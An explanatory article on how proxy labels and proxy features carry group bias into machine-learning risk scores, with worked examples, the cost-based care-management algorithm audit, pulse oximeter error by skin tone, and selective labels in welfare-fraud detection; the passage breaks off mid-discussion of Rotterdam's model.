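# Detecting Bias from Proxy Variables in Training Data

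## How stand-in variables carry bias into training data

Supervised machine learning builds a prediction rule from past cases. Each case pairs known facts about a person, called features, with a recorded outcome, called the label. A hospital might use age, diagnoses and prescriptions as features and next year's medical bill as the label. A training algorithm searches for the rule that best reproduces the labels from the features, and the hospital then applies that rule to new patients. The output is often a risk score, an estimate of how likely the outcome is.

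A proxy is a variable that stands in for one the data doesn't record. Hospitals want to predict who will need care, but no database records need, so developers train models on spending instead. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) lists other proxies: re-arrest for reoffending, loan default for creditworthiness, and a supervisor's review for job performance. Random error in a proxy makes predictions less precise for everyone, but when the error runs in one direction for one group of people, a model will learn it as though it were a fact about that group.

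Y\* is the target outcome, which the decision-maker wants to know. Y is the proxy label, the recorded variable that the model learns to predict. X stands for the features. Z is the protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex or age on which law or policy restricts unequal treatment. In the diagram below, an arrow means "affects".

```
Z ─────► Y* ─────► Y
│                  ▲
└──────────────────┘
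```

The route from Z through Y\* to Y represents real differences. If older people fall ill more often, their records should show more illness. The lower arrow, which bypasses Y\*, represents label bias. For example, two people with the same need end up with different records because one has worse insurance or lives far from a clinic. Since Y\* is usually missing from the data, a gap in Y between two groups looks the same whichever route produced it.

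### Where proxies enter

Label bias often begins with the choice of what to predict. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide for healthcare organisations, call this label choice bias. In their audits, it was far more common than algorithms that predict the right variable inaccurately. Their main example is spending. Black patients in the United States receive less care than equally sick White patients, so an accurate forecast of cost understates their need. Even the right variable can be recorded inaccurately. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, describe instruments whose errors differ between groups, and human annotators whose prejudices affect their labels, such as those who mark tweets in African American English as offensive more often than other tweets.

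Proxies also enter through the features. In a segregated city, a postcode indicates a person's race fairly well. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, map the residents of Boston and find that White residents tend to live closer to the main courthouse than Black residents, so distance from the courthouse carries some information about race. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, gives surnames and occupations as further examples. A proxy feature may still be useful. The length of a person's credit history helps a lender judge risk, but it also indicates the person's age.

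A feature can also do harm when it measures the same quantity with different error in different groups. The best-documented case is the pulse oximeter, which shines two wavelengths of light through a fingertip and estimates blood oxygen from how much of each the tissue absorbs. Melanin absorbs some of that light too. Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, tested five oximeter models that the English health service had lent to Covid patients at home. They compared 11,018 readings from 903 intensive-care patients against arterial blood samples, and measured skin tone with a spectrophotometer instead of inferring it from ethnicity. At the same true oxygen level, readings averaged 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on dark skin than on light skin.

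A difference this small can still matter because clinicians act on cut-offs. Patients at home had instructions to seek help at a reading of 94% or below. Among measurements where true saturation was 92% or lower, the share with a reassuring reading above 94% ranged from 1.2% to 26.9% on light skin and from 7.6% to 62.2% on dark skin, depending on the device. The error measure in the international standard for oximeters, which pools all errors into one average, showed no consistent pattern by skin tone. The measurements came from critically ill patients, and poor circulation can worsen the bias, so the figures may not apply to people at home. However, *Clinical Outcomes Associated With Overestimation of Oxygen Saturation by Pulse Oximetry* (Fawzy, Wu and colleagues, 2023) found a similar disparity in records from ordinary hospital care, where 18.3% of Black patients and 13.0% of White patients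 had dangerously low oxygen despite an acceptable reading.

A model that uses these readings as a feature learns what a reading of 95% means for the average patient in its training data. If most of those patients had light skin, the model will underestimate the danger to a dark-skinned patient with the same reading, even if the label (death within a week, for instance) is accurate. Oximeter readings can also bias labels. Sleep clinics use drops in the reading to decide which breathing disturbances count towards a diagnosis of sleep apnoea. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes a study of two cohorts in which the share of disturbances that met the oxygen criterion was about a fifth lower in Black than in White participants. Scoring by heart rate showed no comparable gap. A model trained to predict the oxygen-based severity score would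 therefore be trained on biased labels.

### A worked example

Take two groups, A and B, of 1,000 people each. In both groups 200 people need care, so Y\* is positive for 20%. The records capture 90% of the people in need in group A and 60% in group B, and they contain no false entries. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, use the same relation to connect arrests with offences:

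recorded rate = capture rate × true rate

The recorded rate is 0.9 × 20% = 18% for group A and 0.6 × 20% = 12% for group B. An analyst with only the records would conclude that need is 50% higher in A than in B, when it is 20% in both groups.

Li and colleagues define label bias as a difference between groups in the probability that Y equals Y\*. In this example, Y and Y\* agree for 980 of the 1,000 people in A, since the records miss 20, and for 920 in B, so the labels are biased under this definition. However, the definition can miss some cases of bias. If the records also listed 60 healthy members of A as ill, agreement would be 92% in both groups and the labels would no longer count as biased, even though the errors would favour A even more.

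Now suppose a model predicts the records well, and 300 people in each group receive a score of 12%. The records list 36 of the 300 in each group as in need, so the score is calibrated, meaning that people with the same score have the same average recorded outcome whichever group they belong to. But if the chance of being missed depends only on the group, 36 records imply 40 people in need in A, where the capture rate is 90%, and 60 in B, where it is 60%. True need is therefore 13.3% in A and 20% in B, so the score understates need in both groups, and more so in B. If a care programme admits everyone who scores 15% or more, a member of A qualifies at a true risk of 16.7%, while a member of B must reach 25%.

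Two other common measures, the true positive rate and AUC, are no better. The true positive rate is the share of real positive cases that the model identifies. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model that reproduced the records without error, giving a score of 1 to everyone recorded as in need and 0 to everyone else, would get a perfect result on both measures when tested against those records, even if the records are wrong about who is in need.

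| Measure | A, against records | B, against records | A, against need | B, against need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 100% | 100% | 90% | 60% |
| AUC | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Positive cases among people who score 0 | 0% | 0% | 2.4% | 9.1% |

Group B contains 200 × 800 = 160,000 pairs of one person in need and one person not in need. The model ranks 96,000 of these pairs correctly and ties the other 64,000. Each tie counts as half a correct ranking, so the AUC is (96,000 + 32,000) / 160,000 = 0.80.

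AUC has a further weakness here because it depends only on the order of the scores. With a more realistic model, the missing records shrink every score in group B by the same proportion, which leaves the order within the group unchanged. The model can then rank the members of B very well by need, with a high AUC in each group, and still place all of them too low in a joint queue with group A.

The main US health survey tests participants' blood for diabetes and also asks whether a doctor has ever diagnosed them with it. A diagnosis requires a visit to a doctor, and Black patients see primary-care doctors less often than White patients with similar health. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues trained a model on doctors' diagnoses alone, then compared its scores with a label that counted either a diagnosis or a positive blood test. The model underestimated risk in every group, most of all for Black,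 Asian and Hispanic people. Including race and ethnicity as features did not correct the bias from the diagnosis label.

### Why leaving out the protected attribute fails

The most common safeguard is to delete the protected attribute, Z, from the data, which is called fairness through unawareness. The Stanford MSE 125 course text *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* describes looking for race in the feature list as the easiest check to do and the hardest to defend.

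Suppose 80% of group A live in the north of a city and 80% of group B in the south, and the model has a postcode but no column for the group. Of the 1,000 people in the north, 800 belong to A and 200 to B. The records show 144 + 24 = 168 of them in need, so the model gives the north a score of 16.8%. The same calculation gives the south 13.2%, although true need is 20% in both areas. Features that revealed the group more fully would push the scores back towards the recorded rates of 18% for A and 12% for B, which the model would have used if the group column had not been deleted.

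Many weak features can together reveal a protected attribute, even without a strong one like a postcode. *Classification*, a chapter of the fairness textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, gives the example of visits to pinterest.com, which in the United States had a slight correlation with being female. One visit reveals little, but a browsing history contains hundreds of similar hints. If 100 independent, normally distributed features each differ between two groups by a fifth of a standard deviation, any one of them separates the groups with an AUC of about 0.56, and all of them together reach 0.92. A model trained without the protected attribute can infer it from such a set and make essentially the same predictions as it would with the attribute.

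Measurement error can also make a variable a stand-in for race. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs*, tried to predict the recorded race of 844 Black and 844 White intensive-care patients, matched on age, gender, diagnosis and severity of illness. Their model reached an AUC of 0.72 using heart rate, breathing rate and the pulse oximeter's reading. The AUC fell to 0.60 when they replaced the oximeter's reading with oxygen measured from arterial blood, so a good part of the racial information came from the device.

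Label bias and proxy features therefore make each other worse. The bias puts a false difference between groups into the records, and the proxies let the model apply that difference to members of the disadvantaged group. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, tested the combination on seven datasets. They flipped positive labels to negative for part of the disadvantaged group, strengthened or weakened the proxies, and in other runs removed members of the group from the training data. They found that label bias combined with proxies could do far more damage than underrepresentation, the problem that gets most of the public attention. However, the flips were artificial, and the unflipped test labels could still have been wrong, particularly in the dataset on reoffending, where the original labels are in doubt.

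If a developer did remove every trace of Z, whether that helped would depend on which arrow produced the gap. It would help in the two-group example, because all 2,000 people would get the same score of 15%, which would be too low by the same amount for both groups. In the diabetes survey, however, the groups differ in Y\* itself. When Chohlas-Wood and colleagues withheld race and ethnicity from a model with the better label, people with an estimated risk of 1% had an actual rate of about 0.5% if they were White and 1.6% if Asian. At the researchers' screening threshold, nearly 14% of Asian patients would have missed a test that was likely to benefit them.

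Some research still supports unawareness, within limits. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) derives conditions under which dropping an input from a model trained on a proxy label improves its predictions of the true outcome. *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* (2025) starts from the finding that equally accurate models can differ substantially in fairness. This is a reason to compare a model with its alternatives before assuming that more inputs are better.

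### Why labels and features need different tests

If the label is sound, an auditor can detect a mismeasured feature by comparing predictions with outcomes for each group, just as comparing oximeter readings with arterial blood measurements reveals a faulty oximeter. If the label is biased, this comparison can falsely reassure the auditor, because it tests predictions against the biased label. Obermeyer and colleagues note that the cost-prediction algorithms would have passed basic accuracy checks, since they predicted cost well for both Black and White patients. Fogliato and colleagues show that a model can be fair as a predictor of re-arrest but unfair as a predictor of reoffending. Li and colleagues conclude that nobody can establish label bias from the data alone. An auditor has to specify Y\* first, then either find a closer measure of it or make an assumption about how the records are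 wrong.

Detecting a proxy feature only requires trying to predict Z from X. Because this test doesn't use the outcome, it can't show whether the label is accurate. Postcodes can predict race in a dataset with flawless labels, and the records in the worked example would undercount need in group B even if no feature predicted group membership.

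## Comparing scores with a closer measure of the real goal

The main test for label choice bias is whether people from different groups who have the same score also have similar values on a closer measure of the target outcome. Obermeyer and colleagues give a procedure for this test in their playbook, where they call the target outcome the "ideal target" and the proxy label the "actual target."

### The procedure

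1. Name the decision that the score informs. This can take some digging. In the playbook's main example, a hospital team calls its software a "risk engine", and the team uses it to choose patients for a programme of extra help.
2. Write down the target outcome and the proxy label side by side. The team wants to know who has health needs that extra help could reduce. The developer's promotional material reveals that the software predicts next year's medical costs.
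3. Find a recorded variable that lies closer to the target outcome than the label does, such as the number of chronic illnesses a patient has.
4. Sort people by score into bins, such as tenths or hundredths. For each group, plot the average of the closer measure in each bin, with a 95% confidence interval.
5. Test the difference between the groups at the score where the decision changes.
6. Repeat the plot with other measures of the target outcome, leaving the scores as they are.

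If M is the closer measure and r is a score, the plot shows this quantity at every r:

gap(r) = average M in group B at score r − average M in group A at score r

If the gap is zero at every score, the score treats the groups alike, as measured by M. If M counts illnesses and the gap is positive, members of B have to be sicker than members of A to get the same score. It helps to draw the plot with the proxy label first, because a gap there means that the model predicts its own label badly for one group. If the gap appears only with M, the label is at fault.

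In step 5, the playbook suggests comparing the average need of everyone above the cut-off, but this can make an unbiased score look biased. Suppose a score predicts the number of illnesses perfectly and a programme admits everyone with four or more. Of 100 people admitted from group A, 80 have four illnesses and 20 have eight, an average of 4.8. Of 100 admitted from group B, 50 have four and 50 have eight, an average of 6. The averages differ although every score is right. Comparing only people whose scores are close to the cut-off avoids this problem.

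Steps 1 and 2 require no data, so an organisation can use them to decide which of its algorithms to test first. The playbook gives six examples from health care:

| Use of the algorithm | Target outcome | Proxy label | Why the two may diverge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing patients for extra care | Health needs | Total cost of care | Hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients with the same needs |
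| Emergency triage | A condition that needs immediate attention | A nurse's rating and the resources the patient will probably use | Resource use varies with race and insurance |
| Deciding where patients go after hospital | Ability to live at home without help | Physical mobility and daily activities | The same loss of mobility affects people on low incomes more |
| Predicting missed appointments | Missing an appointment by choice | Any missed appointment | Some groups face more obstacles to attending |
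| Predicting new disease | Onset of the disease | A diagnosis code on an insurance claim | Coding varies with the doctor, the hospital and the insurer |
| Grading knee X-rays | Severity of osteoarthritis | Severity that a radiologist sees | Radiologists miss some causes of pain in underserved groups |

A label can also be too narrow. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, by Coots, Linn and colleagues, gives the example of the Framingham Risk Score, an early tool for predicting coronary heart disease. The score predicted coronary disease reasonably well for Black patients, but it was a biased guide to overall cardiovascular risk because it left out heart failure, which is more common among Black Americans. Later tools added heart failure to the label.

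### The care-management algorithm

The playbook's main example comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), in which Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients for care management. This programme gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments. PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* identified the algorithm as Impact Pro, a product of the health services company Optum. Outside researchers can rarely examine the workings of commercial software, but this team had the algorithm's inputs, scores and label, along with the patients' later medical records.

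The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured primary-care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm predicted each patient's total medical costs for the following year from a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and past costs. It did not use race. Patients scoring above the 97th percentile automatically became candidates for the programme, and the hospital asked primary-care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

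The researchers first plotted actual costs against the score. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. By this check, the algorithm showed no bias against Black patients.

They then replaced costs with the number of active chronic conditions. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Across the range of scores, Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score.

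To find the cause, the researchers compared spending on equally sick Black and White patients. Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, or $1,144 less when the researchers also held the specific illnesses constant. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

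Lack of insurance can't explain the gap, because everyone in the sample was insured. The study points to other barriers that come with poverty, such as transport and time away from work, and to patients' relationships with their doctors. It cites a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor.

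The researchers also estimated how many places in the programme the bias affected. They compared a White patient above the cut-off with a Black patient below it and swapped the two if the Black patient was sicker, continuing until the next pair was equally healthy. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. However, the simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which a working algorithm would have to predict. The 46.5% therefore measures how unequal the selection was, and is probably higher than a better label could achieve in practice.

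### Retraining on a different label

A second test is to keep the patients, the features and the training method the same and change only the label. If the two labels ranked Black and White patients in the same way, the racial make-up of the highest-scoring group would stay the same. In symbols, R is the score from the first label, R′ is the score from the second, and t is a cut-off that selects equally many people under each:

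P(Black | R > t) = P(Black | R′ > t)

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models on two-thirds of their data and tested them on the remaining third. The first predicted total costs, the second avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of active chronic conditions. None used race. The middle columns below show how much of each outcome occurred among patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores.

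| Label | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black share of top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The researchers built the cost model from the hospital's own data, so the Black share of its top group (14.1%) differs from the commercial algorithm's (17.7%). Changing the model's label from costs to chronic conditions almost doubled the Black share. Predictive performance changed by no more than about four percentage points on any outcome, but the relative changes weren't trivial. The top group's share of total costs fell by about a quarter, and its share of all chronic conditions rose by about 40%.

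The column on avoidable costs matters most for this programme, because care management works mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital. The cost model and the illness model performed almost equally on avoidable costs, at 18.7% and 18.2%. A hospital comparing those figures would have seen little reason to prefer either model, but the choice would have changed who got many of the programme's places.

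Retraining shows how much the results depend on the label, but it can't establish which label is right. It also requires the training features, whereas the plot needs only scores, group membership and the closer measure. Outsiders can redo the plot with the synthetic copy of the data that the researchers released, but they can't retrain the algorithm because the researchers left out the training features to protect privacy.

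The study also tested whether doctors made up for the score's bias. Of the patients the hospital enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Enrolling patients at random from those with similar scores would have made this 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.83). Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have raised the share to 26.9%, and ignoring the cost score and choosing by predicted health alone would have raised it to 29.2%. Doctors therefore corrected at most a small part of the bias.

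Doctors at this hospital had information beyond the score, including details from patients' medical records, but the people they enrolled were still about as likely to be Black as the score alone would imply. This bears on Optum's defence. According to Morse, in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*, the company called the study's conclusions "misleading" because health systems use many data elements other than cost to select patients. In a statement quoted by Government Technology, it said that health systems and doctors could address gaps in care. Other hospitals may do better than this one, but a human reviewer at the end of the process will not necessarily correct the bias.

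### Fitting the measure to the decision

Places in a care-management programme are scarce, so giving one to a healthier patient takes it away from a sicker one. It is therefore natural to compare average need at each score. Emergency triage instead decides who gets a rapid first assessment, which uses few resources, and the medical team can quickly move on if nothing is wrong. Missing a critical condition is much worse than assessing someone unnecessarily.

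Most US emergency departments triage patients with the Emergency Severity Index, which combines a nurse's judgement of urgency with a prediction of how many resources the patient will use. One academic medical centre worried that resource use depended on race and insurance as well as urgency. Emergency doctors and nurses there listed conditions they wouldn't want to miss. Data scientists and doctors then translated the list into diagnoses, laboratory results and outcomes available in the hospital's records. Measured against this list, the index caught critical conditions much better in White patients than in Black patients, although the playbook gives no figures for this result.

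A gap between groups in the share of missed cases doesn't prove label bias on its own. Coots and colleagues applied one lung-cancer risk tool, with the same 2% cut-off for everyone, to participants in a national screening trial. It missed 44% of the Hispanic participants who had lung cancer and 10% of the Black participants who did. They attribute such differences to how risk is distributed, because any single cut-off will miss more of a group's cases when more of them occur among people at low estimated risk. A triage audit could distinguish this effect from label bias by also comparing, across groups, how often patients at the same triage level turned out to have a critical condition.

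For knee X-rays, the closer measure was patients' own reports of pain. Radiologists grade osteoarthritis on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which dates from work on White British populations decades ago. Black patients report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or from damage inside the knee that the grade doesn't capture.

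Researchers tested these explanations on X-rays from 4,172 Americans who had osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. They trained a neural network to predict each patient's reported pain from the X-ray alone, then tested it on 1,295 patients left out of the training data. Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse on average on a 100-point scale. Adjusting for the radiologist's grade reduced the gap to 9.7 points, and adjusting for the network's score reduced it to 6.1. The network must therefore have used information in the X-ray that the grade left out.

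The network predicted pain better than the grade did even within each racial group, so it can't have relied only on inferring a patient's race from the image. When the researchers removed all Black patients from the training data, the network accounted for only about half as much of the racial gap. They couldn't identify which features of the knee the network was using, and it explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade. The difference could still affect treatment, because patients with worse grades are more likely to get knee replacements. Replacing the grade with the network's score would have doubled the share of Black patients' knees potentially eligible for surgery, from 11% to 22%.

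### When the closer measure is biased too

The main objection to this method, which the playbook acknowledges, is that the closer measure may have the same fault as the label. Diagnoses depend on seeing a doctor, so poor access to care lowers a patient's count of chronic conditions as well as their medical costs.

The effect of such an error depends on its direction. If poor access leaves Black patients underdiagnosed, the test understates the bias. Suppose the records captured 80% of Black patients' chronic conditions and 90% of White patients'. The counts of 4.8 and 3.8 at the 97th percentile would then imply true averages of 4.8 / 0.8 = 6.0 and 3.8 / 0.9 = 4.2, so the gap would grow from 1.0 to 1.8. Only a large error in the other direction would remove the gap, with a capture rate for White patients no higher than 79% of the rate for Black patients (3.8 / 4.8). Some error in that direction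 is possible, because Black patients in the sample had fewer outpatient visits but spent more days in hospital, where staff may find and record other conditions.

The other response is to use several measures with different weaknesses, which the playbook calls triangulation. A blood test, for example, doesn't depend on whether a doctor has recorded a diagnosis. At the same algorithm score, Black patients' systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher than White patients', and their HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. They also had worse results for kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia. The playbook describes these results a little more cautiously than the original study, reporting that Black patients were sicker on most of the laboratory values and at most levels of the score. Laboratory values exist only for people who came in for a test,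 so one of the playbook's partners planned to send home blood-sugar testing kits to untested high-risk patients.

Survey data avoid some of the problems with hospital records. *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (Singh and Ramamurthy, 2019) repeated the comparison with a survey that represents the US population living outside institutions. Among the 10% of people with the highest spending, Black respondents had an average of 3.8 chronic conditions and White respondents had 3.5. Black respondents also rated their own health worse and spent 4.9 nights a year in hospital, compared with 2.6 for White respondents. The gap in chronic conditions is in the same direction as in the hospital data but much smaller.

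Across the whole survey sample, Black respondents had fewer diagnosed conditions on average than White respondents (1.80 against 1.97) but rated their physical health worse (2.23 against 2.08 on a scale from 1, excellent, to 5, poor). If an auditor used only one of these measures, the choice could determine which group appeared healthier. These averages aren't adjusted for age, so they don't prove underdiagnosis.

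In *Bias in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Park, Singh and colleagues (2020) found a sharper contradiction. They studied 42,525 Medicaid patients with opioid use disorder and considered a hypothetical model for selecting high-risk patients for treatment with medication. When they trained it on total costs, the Black patients it selected had more physical illness than the White patients (an average of 3.4 against 2.6 on an index of other diseases). But they had fewer psychiatric diagnoses (1.6 against 2.2), and a smaller share overdosed (2.5% against 4.5%). The model's threshold for selection was therefore higher for Black patients when measured by physical illness, but higher for White patients when measured by psychiatric diagnoses or overdoses.

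The researchers tried four labels. With two, the model selected White patients at a higher rate, and with the other two it selected Black patients at a higher rate. Park and colleagues recommend the label most directly connected with the problem being treated, here mental health and substance use. That rule is reasonable, but it depends on a view of what the treatment is for, which more data couldn't settle. Psychiatric diagnoses also depend on access to care. Only 8.6% of Black patients had received medication, compared with 24.1% of White patients, and medication was associated with fewer emergency visits, so unequal treatment may have affected some of the labels.

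Treatment can similarly distort the care-management data, because the programme may change both the health and the costs of the people it enrols. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) re-analysed the synthetic data from the 2019 study, using chronic conditions as an imperfect reference. It found that the cost label's error rates differed substantially between patients inside and outside the programme. It also concluded that this difference was unlikely to affect the original study's main findings, since Obermeyer and colleagues had checked for effects of the programme. Other auditors should make the same check whenever a score has already influenced who received help.

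A measure that seems closer to the goal can also introduce a new bias. Care management should go to the people who would benefit most, and hospitals assume that these are the people with the greatest needs. Predicting the benefit directly might seem better. Some lung-cancer screening models do this by predicting how many years of life a scan would add. Coots and colleagues describe the concern that such models will give less weight to Black patients, whose average life expectancy is shorter for social reasons such as income and where they live. Those inequalities would then affect who gets a scan.

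Coots and colleagues are sceptical of many popular fairness tests. They argue that requiring equal selection rates or equal error rates across groups can harm members of every group. But they accept the finding about the cost algorithm.

### What changed after the 2019 study

Before publishing, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients in its national data. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tested a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. Some of that improvement was to be expected, because the count of chronic conditions was used both in the new label and to evaluate it. Blood pressure or blood sugar would have been a more independent test.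 The researchers began an unpaid collaboration with the company, which aimed to include better health measures in a future version of the algorithm.

New York's regulators sent the company a letter telling it to stop using the algorithm or provide evidence against the study's claims, according to a news story in the AI Incident Database.

Hospitals have become more likely to check their models for bias, though many still don't. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health describes an analysis of 2,425 hospitals in the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey. About 65% used predictive models, and fewer than half had evaluated them for bias. In the 2024 survey, 57% of hospitals with predictive models reported evaluating all or most of them for bias, up from 44% a year earlier. These figures don't measure how many hospitals compared scores with anything other than the label.

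## Checking how labels were recorded and who was checked

An auditor can compare scores with a closer measure of the outcome only if someone has recorded one, and no register lists every crime, false benefit claim or neglected child. The auditor can still learn a good deal by finding out who recorded the label, whom they checked, and what had already happened to those people.

Guerdan and colleagues use the term target variable bias for systematic differences between the outcome that decision-makers care about and the label in the data. Besides the features, the target outcome and the proxy label, their causal diagram includes D, a past decision such as releasing a defendant or investigating a family. It also includes what the people deciding knew but the data leave out, such as what a social worker heard on the phone, labelled U here. In simplified form:

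```
X ──┐
    ├──► D ──► Y* ──► Y
U ──┘    │            ▲
         └────────────┘
```

D has arrows to both Y\* and Y because a decision can change the outcome and also change what ends up in the records, as care management does with patients' health and costs. The full diagram also links X and U directly to Y\* and Y. It gives five sources of bias:

| Source | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
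| Outcome measurement error | Y differs systematically from Y\* | A manager's review stands in for job performance |
| Intervention effects | The decision changes the outcome | Tutoring helps a struggling student pass, so the records show no sign of the original risk |
| Selective labels | The outcome is visible only after one of the possible decisions | Courts can observe reoffending on bail only among defendants they release |
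| Selection bias | X or U influenced past decisions, so the outcome data cover some groups better than others | A re-arrest model performs worse for groups that courts used to deny bail |
| Confounding | U influenced both the decision and the outcome | A doctor treats a patient because of a heart trace missing from the data, and the same heart problem affects the patient's survival |

Only measurement error applies if the decision can't affect the outcome, as when people label online comments as toxic. Most public uses of risk scores can be affected by all five. A tutoring service wants to know who would fail without a tutor, and a bank wants to know who would repay if it granted the loan, but past records contain only what happened after the decision actually made. Guerdan and colleagues cite research showing that models that ignore this underestimate the risk of the people who would benefit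 most from help.

They also recommend the Oracle Test, a thought experiment that requires no data. The tester imagines a model that predicts the proxy label perfectly, then lists the concerns that remain. For example, a perfect forecast of re-arrest would still miss every crime that the police never solve.

### Error rates in the records

Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, give a criterion for labels that result from the true outcome, as a diagnosis results from a disease. The label is unbiased if, among people with the same Y\*, it doesn't depend on the group. For a yes-or-no label, this means that two error rates are the same in every group:

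α = P(Y = 1 | Y\* = 0), the share of true negatives that the records list as positive

β = P(Y = 0 | Y\* = 1), the share of true positives that the records miss

The recorded rate in a group then follows from the true rate, and an auditor who knows α and β can work backwards:

recorded rate = (1 − β) × true rate + α × (1 − true rate)

true rate = (recorded rate − α) / (1 − α − β)

If 20% of a group needs care, and the records miss 10% of those people and wrongly list 7.5% of the rest as needing care, the recorded rate is 0.9 × 20% + 0.075 × 80% = 24%. When both error rates are known, the true rate can be recovered as (24% − 7.5%) / (100% − 10% − 7.5%) = 20%. If each error rate is the same in two groups, and the two rates add up to less than 100%, the errors shrink a real gap between the groups but can't create one.

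*Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* uses this formula to predict what would happen to a person under a particular treatment. It lets α and β vary with the treatment people received, not with their protected group, so an auditor concerned about race would have to estimate them separately for each racial group. The method has three steps:

1. Estimate α and β among people who received the treatment. With two unknowns, this requires two facts about true risk, which the paper calls anchors. If some patients certainly don't have a disease, the rate at which the records say they do is α. If others certainly have it, their recorded rate is 1 − β. A reliable estimate of the true rate in the whole population can replace either anchor.
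2. Estimate each person's chance of receiving the treatment. Give more weight to people who received it although their chance was low, so that the treated people resemble the whole population.
3. Train the model on the recorded labels with a corrected penalty for wrong predictions.

If ℓ(1) is the usual penalty for a prediction when the label is positive, and ℓ(0) the penalty when it is negative, the corrected penalties are:

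corrected ℓ(1) = [(1 − α) ℓ(1) − β ℓ(0)] / (1 − α − β)

corrected ℓ(0) = [(1 − β) ℓ(0) − α ℓ(1)] / (1 − α − β)

Suppose 200 of 1,000 people need care, and the records list 120 of them and nobody else, so α is 0 and β is 40%. The correction counts each recorded positive as 1.67 positives and minus 0.67 negatives. The 120 recorded positives then count as 200 positives and take 80 away from the 880 recorded negatives, leaving 800. Both totals match the true numbers.

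The cost label in the care-management data shows why the error rates have to vary with treatment. Among patients outside the programme, the label had a false positive rate of 37% and a false negative rate of 39%. Among enrolled patients, the rates were 64% and 13%, which is consistent with closer medical supervision raising costs.

The correction depends on accurate estimates of α and β. In simulations with 60,000 cases and 40% of positives missing, a model trained on the recorded labels classified 51% of people correctly. The correction raised this to 74% with the true error rates and 69% with estimated ones, compared with 77% for a model trained on true outcomes. But in two of the five settings tested, correcting with estimated rates was worse than not correcting. When both error rates were 20%, accuracy was 67% with the correction and 75% without it. These simulations satisfied the anchor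 assumptions exactly, which real records may not.

### When suspicion decides who gets a label

Selective labels are harder to correct because some outcomes are missing. Suppose groups A and B each contain 1,000 benefit claimants, and 10% of each group have broken the rules. Officials can investigate 400 people a year. They suspect group B more, so they investigate 300 randomly chosen people from B and 100 from A.

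1. The investigations find 30 rule-breakers in B and 10 in A.
2. A developer labels everyone else "no fraud". The recorded rate is 3% in B and 1% in A.
3. A model trained on these labels rates members of B as three times as risky. The office divides the next 400 investigations in the same proportion, 300 to 100.
4. Investigators again find 30 rule-breakers in B and 10 in A, and the new data appear to confirm the model.

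More years of data would repeat the pattern. The developer could train the model only on people who were investigated. That would work here, because 10% of those investigated in each group had broken the rules, but real investigators rarely choose cases at random. If they investigated members of A only after a strong tip-off and found fraud in 40 of 100 cases, while the rate for B stayed at 10%, the model would rate A as four times as risky as B. Selective labels can therefore bias a model against either group, depending on how investigators chose their cases and how the developer handled people who were not investigated.

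Rotterdam trained its welfare-fraud model only on people it had already investigated, each labelled "yes fraud" or "no fraud". *Suspicion Machines Methodology* (Braun, Constantaras and colleagues) describes how journalists at Lighthouse Reports obtained the model, its code and, through an accidental disclosure, its training data. Between 2017 and 2021 the city used the model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients, and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked in an average year. The model used 315 inputs, including caseworkers' comments on people's appearance.

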